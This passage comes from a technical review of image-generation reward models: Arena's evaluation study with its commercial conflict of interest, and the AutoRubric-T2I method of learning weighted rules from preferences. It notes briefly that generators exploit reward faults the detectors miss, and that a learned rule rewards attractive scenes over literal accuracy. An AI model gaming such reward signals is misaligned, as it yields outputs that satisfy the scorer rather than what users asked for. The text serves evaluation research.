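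All six researchers work for Arena, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Blind voting keeps voters' loyalties from affecting the final scores, but outsiders can't refit the predictor without the votes, and the planned public release contains only 1,000 training prompts. Ban and colleagues reached a win rate of 61.5% using these prompts and PickScore, so others can at least test most of the method.

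The detectors cover only the two exploits that the researchers had noticed. A new exploit would go unpenalised until someone spotted it, wrote a question for it and trained again. Neither detector covers bent rackets or extra limbs, the kind of fault that ArtifactReward was built to find. The predictor is built on Qwen3.6-27B, which also answers the questions for both checklists and both detectors, so a fault that this model can't recognise could go undetected by all of them.

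### AutoRubric-T2I: learning the checklist from preferences

*AutoRubric-T2I*, which shares two authors with the Arena study, derives its checklist from people's choices instead of from each prompt. It uses the same rules for every picture, and needs only 256 compared pairs to learn them:

1. Have Gemini 3 Flash explain why people preferred one picture in each pair, and turn the explanations into general rules.
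2. Have a smaller vision-language model estimate the probability $p_j$ that each picture satisfies rule $j$.
3. Give each rule a weight $w_j$, so that a picture's score is $s=\sum_j w_jp_j$.
4. Keep up to 20 rules with positive weights.
5. Find pairs that the score ranks wrongly, write new rules for them and repeat.

The weights minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, which grows with the size of each weight and so drives the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. Suppose two rules have weights of 1.5 and 0.5. A picture with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 1.4, and one with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 1.35, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an almost even split between them.

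On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, this method reached 62.5% accuracy and HPSv3 reached 59.4%. On HPSv3's own test set, it reached 63.9% and HPSv3 reached 74.0%. The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the learned rules. For each of 20 prompts, thirty people chose the best of four pictures, one from the original generator and three from differently trained versions. They chose the picture from the version trained with the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

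Because the rules come from people's preferences, they can bring back the problem that Arena's faithfulness checklist was meant to solve. One learned set gives a weight of 0.76 to a rule that puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, such as the right number of objects, when the picture looks much better. A rule against omitting requested objects for the sake of an attractive scene gets only 0.02. Developers can at least read such a rule and delete it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a large network. But deleting it might make the score predict people's choices less accurately, since the rule got its weight by helping to predict them.
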